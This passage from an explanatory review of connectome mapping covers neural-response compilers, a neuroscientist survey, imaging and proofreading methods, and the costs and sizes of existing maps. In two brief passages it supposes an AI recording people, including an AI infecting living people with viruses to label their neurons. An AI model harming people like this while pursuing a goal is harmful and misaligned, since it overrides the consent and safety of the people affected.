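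With enough examples, a machine-learning model could learn to predict from images how neural tissue would respond. For each example, researchers would disturb a piece of living tissue in controlled ways, with light, drugs or genetic changes, and record how individual synapses and stretches of neuron responded. They would then preserve and image the same tissue. Where the images left room for doubt, the model could learn to give a range of likely values.

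Kording and colleagues think training the compiler would take measurements of hundreds of classes of synapse, each in different states and under several kinds of disturbance. No such dataset exists. But the compiler wouldn't need recordings from every brain, since neurons and synapses of the same kind should follow similar rules. Once trained, it could run on any sufficiently detailed scan.

They suggest the retina as the first real test. Its cell types are well known, its input is light, and its output is a series of pulses that electrodes can record. If the compiler can't produce a working model of the retina, they accept that the programme fails. A second test, in the roundworm, would check whether adding molecular labels to the known connectome improves predictions. At each stage, they want researchers to agree on the scoring in advance and to test the compiler on drugs and cell types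 absent from its training data. Otherwise, a flexible model could fit its training data and still be useless elsewhere.

They list many possible problems. Small errors in individual synapses might add up across a circuit. Artificial neural networks still work surprisingly well when engineers round off their parameters, but nobody knows whether brains would tolerate similar errors. A compiler trained on one species might not work on another, so a human version would probably need living human tissue or clusters of brain cells grown in a dish. The most worrying problem for scans of the dead is that current labels may not capture some important details, such as the chemical state of a receptor, or that these details may vanish after death.

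### Responding and learning

The compiler would mostly supply rules for how a neuron responds from one moment to the next. Specifying a person also requires rules for how experience changes their synapses over minutes to weeks. A model with only the first kind of rule might recall old memories and perhaps hold a conversation, but it would remember nothing of it afterwards.

The rules of learning are harder to discover. Researchers have to measure a synapse at least twice to see how it changes, but the methods that show the most detail destroy the tissue. They can measure cells in a dish repeatedly, but the conditions are artificial. Changes in a synapse also depend on its recent history, on neuromodulators and on the proteins around it, so a rule that works in one experiment may not hold in a living brain.

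These learning rules are still unknown, but that may not matter much for recording people. If all human neurons of a given type learn in the same way, researchers could work out the rule from anyone's tissue, years after the scans. Some rules may vary with a person's genes, but the genome could be read from almost any of that person's cells.

Details that vary from person to person may be impossible to recover later. Suppose the number of receptors of a certain kind at each synapse turns out to be essential. If that number follows reliably from the size of the synapse and the types of the two cells, software could fill it in later from a plain wiring diagram. But if it also depends on the person's experiences, in a way that leaves the shape of the synapse unchanged, the diagram doesn't capture it, and better theories won't recover it unless someone has kept the tissue.

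Some details missing from a scan may be recoverable from those it records. McKenzie and colleagues point out that the amounts of different molecules in the brain are highly correlated, so measuring some would make it possible to estimate the rest. They think the right target is a connectome annotated with biomolecules, and they allow for some damage to it. Other losses may be harmless. A scan probably can't capture a person's exact mix of neuromodulators at the moment of death, but that mix changes between waking and sleeping without changing who the person is.

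### What neuroscientists think

Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed 312 neuroscientists between August and October 2024. Of these, 33 had published on the physical basis of memory or closely related topics, and 279 had presented work at a conference on computational neuroscience. The response rates were only 12% for the first group and 7% for the second, and about a quarter of those who started did not finish. The invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, which should have reduced self-selection by brain preservation enthusiasts.

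The main question was about aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, which fixes a brain with chemicals and then stores it at very low temperature. Assuming the procedure had gone perfectly, participants gave their probability that the brain "would retain sufficient information to theoretically decode at least some long-term memories". The median answer was 41%.

The answers behind that median clustered around two peaks, near 75% and near 10%, so relatively few people gave an answer close to the median itself. The memory specialists had a median of 30%, against 50% for the conference group, but with so few specialists the difference could easily be due to chance. Participants' estimates correlated closely with the answers they expected from their colleagues, which suggests that many did not realise how divided the field was.

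Participants were less divided about the wiring itself, with about 71% agreeing that long-term memories consist primarily of lasting changes in connections and synaptic strengths, rather than in molecular or subcellular details. But only 46% agreed that someone could in theory read a specific memory from a static snapshot of a whole brain, even one that included its biomolecules, while 32% disagreed. When asked what else might be necessary, participants most often chose measurements of changing neural activity. A majority also thought that reading a memory would, in at least some cases, require the types and locations of individual biomolecules, which a plain connectome doesn't include.

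Participants also estimated the probability that a full emulation accurately reproducing the original brain's long-term memory behaviour could be built from a detailed structural map of one animal's brain and recordings of activity from other members of its species. The median was 40%, almost the same as for decoding a few memories, although an emulation would need far more information. Participants may have based both answers mainly on whether they thought static structure holds memories at all. When the scenario included recordings from the mapped animal's own brain cells, the median rose to 62%.

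## How is a dead brain scanned at the level of synapses?

Every method that has mapped a brain's synapses is destructive. The animal dies, and its brain is chemically treated and usually cut to pieces. Technicians fix the tissue with preservative chemicals, stain it to make the cells visible, cut it, and image the pieces. Software then aligns the images and segments them, meaning it divides them into separate cells. In the last step, called proofreading, people or other software correct the mistakes.

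The physical steps can't be redone, so a torn or missing slice of brain leaves a permanent gap in every fibre that ran through it. Alignment, segmentation and proofreading need only stored images, so anyone who keeps the images can repeat them later with better software. An AI in a hurry to record people could postpone most of the computing if it had enough storage for the images, which take up far more space than the finished map.

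Laboratories also start with very fresh tissue. They usually pump fixative through the blood vessels as they kill the animal, so the brain has almost no time to decay. Robots that reached a body hours after death would find more decayed tissue.

### Why the voxels have to be so small

Synapses are 200 to 800 nanometres wide, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. The thinnest axons are only about 50 nanometres wide and lie packed against other fibres, so they need a finer scan. A voxel 50 nanometres across would usually cover parts of two neighbouring fibres and blur away the membranes between them. At 20 nanometres, two or three voxels fit across the axon, and at 10 nanometres, five do. Neuroscientists therefore usually ask for voxels of 10 to 20 nanometres.

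In *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics*, Collins, Huffman and Koene (2025) use a slightly looser rule, based on maps that people have managed to trace. They accept cubic voxels of up to 18 nanometres, or voxels up to 13 nanometres across and 46 nanometres deep. Resolution, the smallest distance at which two details still look separate, is normally at least twice the voxel size, and a blurry microscope can make it worse even when the voxels are small.

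Following an axon for one millimetre in 20-nanometre steps takes 50,000 images, and a mistake in any of them can lead the trace into the wrong cell. Some axons are much longer and run from the top of the brain to the lower end of the spinal cord.

### Electron microscopy

Electron microscopes can resolve details far finer than a synapse. Unstained brain tissue shows little contrast under them, so technicians soak it in osmium or other heavy metals, which bind to membranes and outline each cell. Laboratories can now stain a whole mouse brain evenly in one piece, but a larger brain would have to be cut into slabs first. Slabs about 1 millimetre thick have worked well so far, though Zanichelli and colleagues warn that cutting them smoothly gets harder as brains get bigger.

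Electrons penetrate at most a few hundred nanometres of tissue, so an electron microscope has to image the brain in extremely thin layers (Bosch, Aidukas and colleagues, 2025, *Nondestructive X-ray tomography of brain tissue ultrastructure*). In transmission electron microscopy, a machine slices the tissue into sections 30 to 100 nanometres thick, and the beam passes through each one to a camera. In scanning electron microscopy, a focused beam sweeps across a surface and detectors collect the electrons that come back.

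A scanning microscope can image the top of a solid block, remove a thin layer and image the new surface. A diamond knife removes 25 to 100 nanometres at a time. An ion beam can remove as little as 5 nanometres, which gives cubic voxels but is slower over large areas. Both methods destroy each layer, so it can be imaged only once. Sections collected on tape or a silicon wafer can be imaged again, but they can fold, warp or go missing.

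Cutting is fast compared with imaging. A system called GridTape collects more than 4,000 sections a day, each 40 nanometres thick and about 1 square millimetre in area. Together they contain 0.16 cubic millimetres of tissue, and imaging that much in a day would take about 16 of the fastest transmission microscopes.

Engineers have sped up scanning microscopes by splitting the beam. Current models have 91 beams, each covering its own small patch. They can reach 3.6 billion voxels a second in bursts, but Zanichelli and colleagues estimate the effective rate at 100 to 200 million once downtime and sample changes are included. Transmission microscopes spend much of their time moving the sample. One design steers the beam across nine neighbouring areas before each move, which eliminates eight of every nine moves. Its designers project that a $500,000 microscope will image 0.3 cubic millimetres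 a month. A 61-beam scanning microscope costing about $4 million has achieved a little under 0.1 cubic millimetres a month.

Heavy-metal stains do not show which proteins are present, though software can infer some chemistry from shape, including which neurotransmitter a neuron probably releases. To see a particular receptor, researchers generally have to label it, photograph the tissue with a light microscope and match those photographs to the electron microscope images.

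### Expansion microscopy

Light microscopes can show specific molecules easily, but they blur details closer together than about 250 nanometres. Expansion microscopy gets around this limit by making the tissue bigger. Technicians grow a water-absorbing gel throughout the tissue and attach the tissue's molecules to it. When they add water, the gel swells and pulls the molecules apart while roughly keeping their arrangement.

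The first version, in 2015, reached a resolution of about 70 nanometres, which is too coarse for thin axons. LICONN (light-microscopy-based connectomics) was the first method to trace densely packed neurons and their synapses this way. In *Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue*, Tavakoli, Lyudchik and colleagues (2025) pumped a fixative containing acrylamide, a building block of the gel, through mice. They then sliced the brains and added chemicals called epoxides, which gave the proteins more points of attachment. After the gel formed, they used heat and chemicals to break down the tissue's mechanical structure so that it could stretch.

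Water then swelled the sample about fourfold. A second gel, which does not swell, held the sample at that size while a third gel formed inside the first two. The third gel then expanded the sample again, leaving it about 16 times as large in each direction and 3,700 times as large in volume. A fluorescent dye that sticks to nearly all proteins made the cells visible. The microscope could separate details 280 nanometres apart sideways and 730 nanometres apart in depth, or about 20 and 50 nanometres in the original tissue.

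Tavakoli and colleagues imaged about a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex in 6.5 hours, at 17 million voxels a second, using a type of confocal microscope found in many biology laboratories. To check whether the fibres were traceable, they had two people trace 37 stretches of axon. A separate fluorescent marker, hidden from the tracers, showed the true course of each stretch. The tracers made one error in a total of 0.88 millimetres. That is good for short stretches, but at the same rate, tracing an axon 10 centimetres long would produce more than 100 errors. The rate itself is uncertain because it is based on a single error.

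LICONN can show molecules and tissue structure in the same images. Tavakoli and colleagues used antibodies to label proteins found only at excitatory synapses or only at inhibitory ones, which let them tell the two kinds apart directly. An antibody is about 10 nanometres long, which would normally blur the position of its target. Attaching it after the first expansion reduces that error to less than a nanometre at the tissue's original scale. The harsh treatment destroys some of the features antibodies recognise, so not every protein can be labelled. Researchers have labelled about 20 proteins in expanded tissue by staining it repeatedly, but each round adds imaging time.

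Light-sheet microscopes are faster because they illuminate a whole plane of the sample at once. The fastest design for expanded tissue, ExA-SPIM, has voxels at least 1,000 nanometres wide. Collins and colleagues calculate that even 24-fold expansion would reduce their effective size only to about 42 by 42 by 104 nanometres, which is too coarse. A more promising design images the top of the gel, dissolves it with ultraviolet light and moves down. It imaged a mouse's olfactory bulb in ten days after a twofold expansion. The images were sharp enough to follow axons, but not sharp enough for some dendrites and synapses. Expanding the same tissue 4.5-fold should be enough, according to Collins and colleagues, but imaging it would then take about 114 days.

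Cutting is a bigger problem for expansion microscopy than for electron microscopy. A human brain expanded 24-fold could be more than 3.5 metres long, so it would have to be cut into pieces before or after swelling. Collins and colleagues know of no reliable way to do this at either stage without risking damage to the fibres at the cuts. Swelling can also distort tissue over long distances, which makes it harder to match the pieces afterwards.

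### Giving each neuron a barcode

If every neuron carried its own label, software could match two pieces of the same cell without following the fibre between them. Park, Sheridan and colleagues (2025), in *Combinatorial protein barcodes enable self-correcting neuron tracing with nanoscale molecular context*, used viruses to deliver genes for 18 harmless marker proteins to a mouse's hippocampus. Each infected neuron took up a random selection of the genes and filled with the corresponding proteins, whose combination served as its barcode. Each protein is either present or absent, so there are 2¹⁸ possible barcodes, or about 262,000. They expanded the tissue fivefold and read the barcodes by staining and imaging it several times.

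With the barcodes, software could trace fibres eight times as far without an error as it could with a single fluorescent protein, and could reconnect fibres across gaps of up to hundreds of micrometres, where tracing by shape would fail. The method, called PRISM, also works with coarser images than LICONN does. Its voxels measure 35 by 35 by 80 nanometres, so each covers about 40 times as much tissue as one of LICONN's.

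The neurons have to make the proteins themselves, so the viruses must reach them while the brain is alive. Barcodes of this kind therefore can't be used on anyone who has already died, including the victims in *AI 2027*. In Greenblatt's scenario, an AI could infect living people first and wait for the proteins to spread, but it would need viruses that reach far more cells. Park and colleagues labelled only some of the neurons in a small region, and Zanichelli and colleagues describe a virus that reaches 5 to 20% of the brain's cells when injected into a vein. Barcodes would also repeat in a large brain. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that with 25 proteins instead of 18, about 10 million human neurons would share a barcode with a neuron they connect to, though their positions would help tell many of them apart.

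### X-ray imaging

X-rays can pass through millimetres or even centimetres of tissue, so they could in principle image a thick block whole, which avoids the risk of losing thin sections. The sharpest images require a synchrotron, a large ring in which fast-moving electrons give off intense X-rays. Few synchrotrons exist, and researchers compete for time on them.

Bosch and colleagues used ptychography, in which a narrow beam moves across the sample in small steps and a detector records how the tissue scatters it at each one. Software reconstructs an image from these patterns, and repeating the process from many angles gives a three-dimensional picture. They call the method nondestructive because the block of tissue survives the scan, but the brain is dead and stained with heavy metals.

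The main obstacle is radiation damage. The dose needed rises with the fourth power of the improvement in resolution, so seeing details one-fifth the size takes 625 times as much radiation. Bosch and colleagues cooled their samples to below −178 °C and used software to correct for tissue warping during the scan. The usual resin lost material at doses above 600 million grays, so they also replaced it with one developed for nuclear reactors and aircraft. (A whole-body dose of about five grays often kills a person.) Tissue in the new resin kept its fine structure after more than 11 billion grays.

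The imaging reached a resolution of 38 nanometres in a sample of about 10 by 10 by 5 micrometres. Matching LICONN's 20 nanometres would take about 13 times the dose. In a test on a sample imaged somewhat less sharply, people looked for synapses in 240 cubes of tissue and found 65% of those that electron microscopy later confirmed. About 80% of the synapses they reported were real. Results seemed better in the more sharply imaged sample, but that test used only 29 cubes. Automatic tracing still made mistakes on the thinnest fibres.

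Later work has not clearly improved on this. *The hard X-ray ptychography endstation at the Taiwan Photon Source* (2026) reports a resolution of 6.9 nanometres, but only for flat images, and three-dimensional imaging is still in development. *Critical point drying of brain tissue for X-ray phase-contrast imaging* (2026) used 100-nanometre voxels. Thick blocks can already be imaged quickly at lower resolution, but nobody has yet imaged them in synaptic detail. SYNAPSE, a collaboration of synchrotrons mostly in Asia, can image a cubic millimetre of brain per minute in slabs 2 to 3 millimetres thick, but its 300-nanometre resolution is far too coarse to map synapses.

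### Comparing the methods

The rates and costs below come from an appendix by Kording and colleagues, who collected many of the numbers from other scientists and claim only order-of-magnitude accuracy. The figures for level of detail come from the studies described above.

| Method | Detail, at the tissue's original size | Voxels per hour | Cost per trillion voxels | Molecular content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
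| Scanning electron, one beam | Layers 25–100 nm deep | 10¹⁰ | $10,000 | Heavy-metal stain only |
| Scanning electron, many beams | 4 × 4 × 33 nm voxels | 10¹¹ | $1,000 | Heavy-metal stain only |
| Transmission electron, steered beam | 3.6 × 3.6 × 45 nm voxels | 8 × 10¹¹ | $150 | Heavy-metal stain only |
| Expansion, confocal microscope | 10 × 10 × 26 nm voxels (LICONN) | 10¹¹ | $1,000 | Any target with a working dye or antibody |
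| Expansion, ExA-SPIM light sheet | 42 × 42 × 104 nm voxels, if expanded 24-fold | 10¹² to 10¹³ | $10 to $100 | Any target with a working dye or antibody |
| Synchrotron X-ray | 38 nm resolution at best | 10¹⁰ | $10,000 | Heavy-metal stain only |

The figure of $1,000 per trillion voxels is uncertain. Kording and colleagues list the many-beam microscope at $575 an hour, which comes to nearly $6,000 per trillion voxels at their stated speed. At the effective speeds that Zanichelli and colleagues give, the same hourly rate would come to roughly $1,000. But they also report running costs of $1,000 to $5,000 an hour for advanced electron microscopes, which at those speeds would come to between about $1,400 and $14,000 per trillion voxels.

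Voxels per hour is also an imperfect way to compare microscopes, because voxels differ in size. The 61-beam microscope took 326 days to image a cubic millimetre of human cortex. LICONN's ordinary confocal microscope would take about 285 days to cover the same volume at the speed of its 6.5-hour run, because each of its voxels holds nearly five times as much tissue. A real project would take longer because of breakdowns and sample changes. ExA-SPIM has the cheapest voxels in the table, but they are too large to trace a dense tangle of axons.

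The table leaves out photoemission electron microscopy, a fast method, because its resolution is harder to find than its rate. It shines light on a section and forms an image from the electrons that the light knocks out. Kording and colleagues list its rate as 7 × 10¹² voxels an hour, nearly nine times that of the steered beam.

### From images to cells

Neighbouring images have to line up before software can trace anything. Poor alignment is a leading cause of tracing errors, because a thin axon shifted sideways between two sections may appear to continue into a neighbouring axon. Zanichelli and colleagues cite methods that leave as few as 0.06% of image pairs misaligned. If each pair is two successive 40-nanometre sections, an axon would cross about 15 misaligned pairs per millimetre.

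Segmentation then relies on neural networks trained on images of tissue in which people have marked the individual cells. One common type, the U-Net, can estimate whether each voxel lies on a cell boundary, and another program groups the voxels inside each boundary into an object. A flood-filling network handles one cell at a time. It starts from a single voxel, predicts which nearby voxels belong to the same cell, moves to the edge of the filled region and repeats until it finds no more voxels to add.

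*ConnectomeBench* (2025) describes the two main kinds of error. A split error breaks one neuron into several pieces, and a merge error joins pieces of different neurons. A split error usually removes only the neuron's synapses beyond the break. A merge error can do much more damage. If the software joins two touching axons at one point, both neurons appear in the map as a single cell, and thousands of synapses are assigned to the wrong neuron, including many far from the mistake.

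Mergers also compound. If cell A is wrongly joined to B, and B to C, all three become one object. In a simple model where false joins link neurons at random, an average of two per neuron fuses about 80% of the neurons in the map into one object. Engineers therefore tend to accept many splits at first to avoid mergers.

Tavakoli and colleagues did this with LICONN. Their flood-filling network made 413 splits but no mergers when tested on 99 fibres that people had traced by hand. A second program compared neighbouring fragments and joined those that seemed to belong together. This reduced the splits to 31 without merging any axons or dendrites, though it attached some spines to the wrong place. After people had proofread the whole volume, no axons or main dendrite branches in the test were split, but there was one merger, and about 4% of spines were still detached or wrongly attached.

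### How much proofreading software can do

Human proofreaders look at the reconstructed cells in three dimensions, check suspicious places against the original images, and cut or join the pieces. In one cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, about 1,500 finished cells took more than a million edits, or over 650 each, according to Park and colleagues. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that proofreading the nearby axon branches of one of the hardest cells takes about 40 hours. E11 Bio (2024), a research organisation, estimated that proofreading in a large electron microscopy project would cost $7 billion to $21 billion, compared with $300 million for imaging. E11 Bio develops PRISM as an alternative to this work, so it has a reason to stress the expense, but others also consider proofreading the main bottleneck.

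Several programs now do part of the proofreading. NEURD finds merge errors using rules about what neurons normally look like. *Autoproof* (2025) instead trains models on corrections people have already made, and tests them during the proofreading of real invertebrate maps. RoboEM follows a fibre through the images, steering like a self-driving car to avoid crossing membranes. Collins and colleagues report that it resolved split errors 3.5 times as well as flood-filling networks. RoboEM's developers estimated that it cost 1/400 as much as paying people to reach a similar error rate.

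The largest reported gain comes from PATHFINDER, which generates many possible ways to assemble the fragments and uses a second model, with a wider view, to identify the ones that look like real neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues report that it increased proofreading throughput 84-fold. If that gain applied to the 40-hour cells, each would take about half an hour to proofread. But the gain may be smaller on damaged tissue, because the test used high-quality images and missing sections are a major cause of the errors that people must correct.

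Proofreading was not yet fully automatic in early 2026. *A multi-resolution imaging and analysis pipeline for comparative circuit reconstruction in insects*, published that February, estimated that fully analyzing the largest maps would still take many person-years. General-purpose AI may take over more of the work. *ConnectomeBench* tests whether language models can proofread. Like *Autoproof*, it draws on decisions made by human proofreaders, which can also be used to train better tools.

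## How much brain has been mapped so far?

The largest brain mapped completely at the level of synapses is a fruit fly's. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons and about 30 million times the volume. Researchers have also mapped pieces of mouse and human cortex about a cubic millimetre in size, but no mammal's whole brain.

Projects use "complete" for different stages of mapping. Some have images of an entire brain but have not yet traced its cells. Others have segmented the images, and a few have also proofread every neuron.

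### Worms and flies

The first connectome, published in 1986, covers the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans*. It took 16 years, according to Google's *Mouse brain research is helping us better understand human minds*. Zanichelli and colleagues describe it as a composite, so it is not a record of any one worm. Researchers have since mapped individual worms of both sexes and at five stages of development, and about ten such datasets now exist. *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, a web summary of the same survey, gives the worm about 6,200 synapses and a volume of 0.002 cubic millimetres, roughly that of the whole animal.

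The first complete fruit fly connectome, from 2023, came from a larva. Dattaro reports in *How Larval Fruit Fly Brains Convert Sensory Signals to Movement* that researchers assembled it from nearly 5,000 slices of one six-hour-old female. The connectome has 3,016 neurons joined by 548,000 synapses.

An adult fly has about 50 times as many neurons. Davi Bock's laboratory took 21 million images of one adult female's brain, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026). In 2019 scientists and experienced proofreaders began correcting the segmentation through an online project called FlyWire, and in October 2024 they published the resulting map, which contains 139,255 proofread neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Shiu and colleagues' models of feeding and grooming use an earlier version of this map.

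The largest finished map is of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, the insect counterpart of a spinal cord. Berg, Beckett and colleagues published it in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (*Cell*, 3 September 2026). Their preprint, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (2025), describes how they made it. Seven ion-beam electron microscopes ran for 13 months to image 0.082 cubic millimetres of tissue in cubic voxels 8 nanometres across. Proofreading the 166,691 neurons then took about 44 person-years.

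Berg and colleagues have good evidence that they found nearly every neuron. Of the 141,780 cell nuclei that their software identified as neuronal, 98.9% are in a proofread cell. The record of synapses is much less complete. The software detected 46 million sites where a neuron releases neurotransmitter and 312 million where another neuron receives it, because one release site in a fly usually faces several receivers. The team could assign 94% of the release sites to a proofread neuron, but only 42% of the receiving sites. They know both cells for 40.1% of the connections, or about 125 million. Most of the others presumably end on small fragments that nobody has attached to a cell, because the team checked only fragments with more than 100 connections. About 18% of the synapses that the software detected were false, and it missed about 19% of the real ones.

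These gaps matter less for strong connections. If two neurons share dozens of synapses, the map will almost certainly show them as connected even if it misses half of those synapses. It could easily miss a connection made of only one or two. If an animal's memories depend on many weak connections, a map could include every neuron and still lose some of those memories.

A map of an adult female's brain and nerve cord has larger gaps. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (2026) reports that 155 proofreaders spent 38.6 person-years on the map over about three and a half years. It contains about 156,000 neurons, some of them only roughly proofread. About 9,400 cells are missing because the tissue did not include the outermost layer of the visual system. The team has identified the cells on both sides of only 18% of the synapses.

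### A young zebrafish

Larval zebrafish are vertebrates, like humans, and their brains are small enough to image whole. Two large projects have done so. Harvard University released one dataset, Fish1, with Google. It comes from a seven-day-old fish and includes 187,053 cell bodies in the brain, spinal cord and nearby clusters of nerve cells. The team also scanned the fish with a light microscope, which let them mark about 41,000 cells by neurotransmitter type. Software has segmented the images, and outside researchers can proofread whichever neurons interest them. Google Research's *Open datasets* reports 30 million synapses in Fish1 but says it isn't a comprehensive map of the brain.

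The other project, Fish Fire&Wire, is a collaboration between Google, Harvard and Janelia, a research campus in Virginia. It covers about 140,000 neurons in a six-day-old zebrafish whose brain activity the researchers had recorded while it was alive. Google Research calls the result the first complete connectome of a vertebrate and says that the team finished a draft in 2026. But Janelia's *Fish Fire&Wire* describes the work as "not yet complete", with proofreaders still in the middle of about 35 person-years of corrections. In September 2026, *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026), by two Google scientists, still referred to the fully proofread map as upcoming.

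Assuming a working year of 2,000 hours, mapping the male fly took about 32 minutes of human work per neuron. The female brain and nerve cord took about 30 minutes per neuron, and the zebrafish plan also comes to 30 minutes. Max Schons, who led the survey by Zanichelli and colleagues, gives a similar range of 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026). He puts a mouse neuron at 40 hours or more.

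### Fragments of mouse and human cortex

In 2016 the US government began MICrONS, which The New York Times (2025) describes as a $100 million effort to scan a cubic millimetre of mouse brain. The results, published in April 2025, took more than 150 scientists over seven years, according to *Scientists map unprecedented detail of connections and visual perception*, a press release from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The sample comes from the visual cortex of one male mouse, and the team recorded the activity of neurons in the sample before killing the mouse. Zanichelli and colleagues count about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses in it. Software has segmented the whole block, but people have proofread only a small fraction of its neurons.

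The human sample is about the same size and comes from one woman's temporal cortex, at the side of the brain. Shapson-Coe and colleagues published the final version of their map in 2024. Its 1.4 petabytes of images contain about 57,000 cells, including 16,000 neurons and 32,000 glia, according to Google Research. Only 104 of the neurons had been fully proofread when Zanichelli and colleagues did their survey. They put the sample at about 0.00007% of the brain, less than a millionth.

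| Map | Volume (mm³) | Neurons | Synapses | Stage reached | Human brain's volume as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm, 1986 | 0.002 | 302 | 6,200 | Complete, but a composite | 600 million |
| Larval fly, 2023 | – | 3,016 | 548,000 | All neurons traced | – |
| Female fly brain, 2024 | 0.04 | 139,255 | Over 50 million | Proofread | 30 million |
| Male fly brain and nerve cord, 2026 | 0.082 | 166,691 | 125 million with both cells known | Proofread | 15 million |
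| Zebrafish larva (Fish Fire&Wire), 2026 | 0.08 | About 140,000 | Still changing | Segmented, with proofreading under way | 15 million |
| Mouse visual cortex, 2025 | 1 | 120,000 | 523 million | Segmented, with few neurons proofread | 1.2 million |
| Human temporal cortex, 2024 | 1 | 16,000 | 150 million | Segmented, with 104 neurons proofread | 1.2 million |

Comparing brains by neuron count underestimates how much scanning remains, because scanning time depends on volume. Neurons in larger brains have longer branches and more tissue around them, so a human brain has about 50 times as much volume per neuron as a fly brain. A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse brain but about 2,700 times the volume.

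The number of neurons in finished maps grew about 550-fold between 1986 and 2026, from the worm to the male fly. A human brain would require a further increase of about 500,000-fold.

### How much wiring differs between individuals

Every map in the table except the 1986 worm shows a single individual, so researchers can compare one animal's wiring with another's. Adult flies offer the best opportunity for this because several large maps of them are available.

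Flies are very alike at the level of cell types. Berg and colleagues sorted the male's neurons into 11,691 types by shape and connections, and matched 97.5% of the neurons to a type in at least one other fly's map. In the map of the female brain and nerve cord, 93.1% of the neurons in the central brain and cord had a match. The number of synapses between matched types also agreed closely with earlier maps.

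Some apparent differences were classification mistakes. When researchers first matched FlyWire to an older map of half a fly brain, they had to revise more than 44% of the older map's cell types. Berg and colleagues had to reclassify only about 4% of FlyWire's neurons, which suggests that the catalogue of types is becoming reliable.

The researchers measured differences between the sexes most carefully. In the fly brain, they found 7,205 cell types that look the same in males and females, 114 that differ in shape, 262 that only the male has and 69 that only the female has. MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) reports that just under 5% of the male's brain neurons are specific to males or differ in form. Those neurons connect to so many others that 12% of the male's brain neurons are wired differently, compared with 4%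 of the female's.

It is much harder to say how far two flies of the same sex differ. Januszewski and Jain say only that the new map will let researchers "begin to see" variation between individuals in the parts of the brain that males and females share. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* lists three reasons why a neuron might have no clear match: the flies' genes, chance events during development, and flaws in the data. The flaws are large enough to hide much of the variation caused by genes and development. If a weak connection appears in one fly's map but not in another's, the second fly may lack it, or its map may have missed it.

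A matching cell type is also a loose standard for recording an individual. Two neurons can have the same shape and kinds of partner but differ in how many synapses they make with each one. Two people could presumably share every type of neuron but no memories. The fly results support the idea of storing a species' common plan once, but they don't show how much more an archive would need for each individual.

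Most of this work does not aim to capture individuals. Schons expects the first brain emulations to be generic, because researchers will have to combine data from many animals to get enough. He considers copying a particular person's memories and personality a further, more speculative step.

### The falling cost per neuron

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the first worm connectome cost $16,500 per neuron in 2025 dollars, or about $5 million in total, counting everything from preparing the tissue to proofreading. Recent larval zebrafish projects cost roughly $100 per neuron, about 165 times less. Zanichelli and colleagues attribute the drop to faster electron microscopes and AI software that reduced the need for human labour.

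The zebrafish figure is consistent with one project's spending. Schons reports that recording and mapping the same fish has cost more than $10 million since 2019, or more than $70 for each of its 140,000 neurons. That total includes the recordings of brain activity.

The trend does not hold for mammals, whose neurons are larger and have many more branches. Schons puts proofreading alone at about $1,000 per rodent neuron. MICrONS cost around $800 per neuron if its whole budget is divided by the number of cells in the block, and most of those cells still need proofreading. Schons calculates that for a whole brain to cost about $1 billion, the total cost per neuron would have to fall to $10 for a mouse and one cent for a human.

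### What a whole mouse brain would take

The Wellcome Trust, a British medical research charity, estimated in 2023 what it would take to map all 70 million neurons in a mouse brain. According to Schons's summary, imaging would cost $200 million to $300 million and take about five years with 20 electron microscopes running in parallel. The images would fill about 500 petabytes. Human proofreading would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion, and the whole project could take up to 17 years.

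The imaging part of the mouse plan looks realistic. Twenty microscopes running without a break for five years would each have to cover about 4.4 cubic millimetres a year. The male fly project managed only about 0.01 per microscope, but it used a slow method that removes extremely thin layers. The steered-beam microscope's designers project that it will cover 0.3 cubic millimetres a month, or 3.6 a year, which is close to the required rate.

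The proofreading estimate is less certain. It works out at $100 to $300 per neuron. At Schons's figure of $1,000 per neuron for rodents, proofreading would cost $70 billion. If the PATHFINDER software's 84-fold improvement in proofreading held across a whole mouse brain, Wellcome's range would fall to between about $80 million and $250 million, roughly the cost of imaging. Zanichelli and colleagues agree that the newest tools make proofreading and imaging costs similar, though they are describing blocks of about a cubic millimetre.

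Schons is even more optimistic. He thinks expansion microscopy, protein barcodes and PATHFINDER could together map a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million. Elsewhere in the essay, he puts the first mouse connectome in the low hundreds of millions of dollars and later ones in the tens of millions, since the microscopes would already be paid for. These figures assume that people will soon need to do almost no proofreading. They also depend on combining advances that different groups have demonstrated only separately.

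The main public effort is BRAIN CONNECTS, which NIH launched in 2023. According to Schons, it aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to build the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033. A Harvard-led centre in the programme plans to image 10 cubic millimetres and map the hippocampal formation. NIH's *BRAIN CONNECTS* (2024) says the images are expected to exceed tens of petabytes, and that the whole brain is 50 times larger than the imaged volume. NIH BRAIN Initiative's *From the BRAIN Director* says the programme will take many years.

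Nobody appears to have finished mapping a whole mouse brain by late 2026. That September, Januszewski and Jain described the current work as "mapping a portion of the mouse brain" and said the male fly's map was the largest by number of neurons. Even if BRAIN CONNECTS meets its 2028 target, it will have scanned only about one 80,000th as much tissue as a human brain contains.

The Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle that leads another of the programme's centres, thinks electron microscopy can reasonably be extended to an entire mouse brain. It considers a whole human brain impossible by the same method because of the amount of data. That objection would weaken if storage became cheap enough or if software could compress the images as they came in. For now, the institute's project for larger brains uses lower resolution, and its eventual goal is the complete human brain.

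## Could a living brain be scanned without destroying it?

All the methods that can map synapses need dead tissue. A scanner that worked on living people would avoid the problem of decay and could also record how each person's neurons behave, but no such scanner exists. Magnetic resonance, light, ultrasound and X-rays all run into physical limits long before they reach the 10- to 20-nanometre voxels needed to trace thin axons. Machines inside the brain might get around these limits, but nobody knows how to build them.

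### Magnetic resonance imaging

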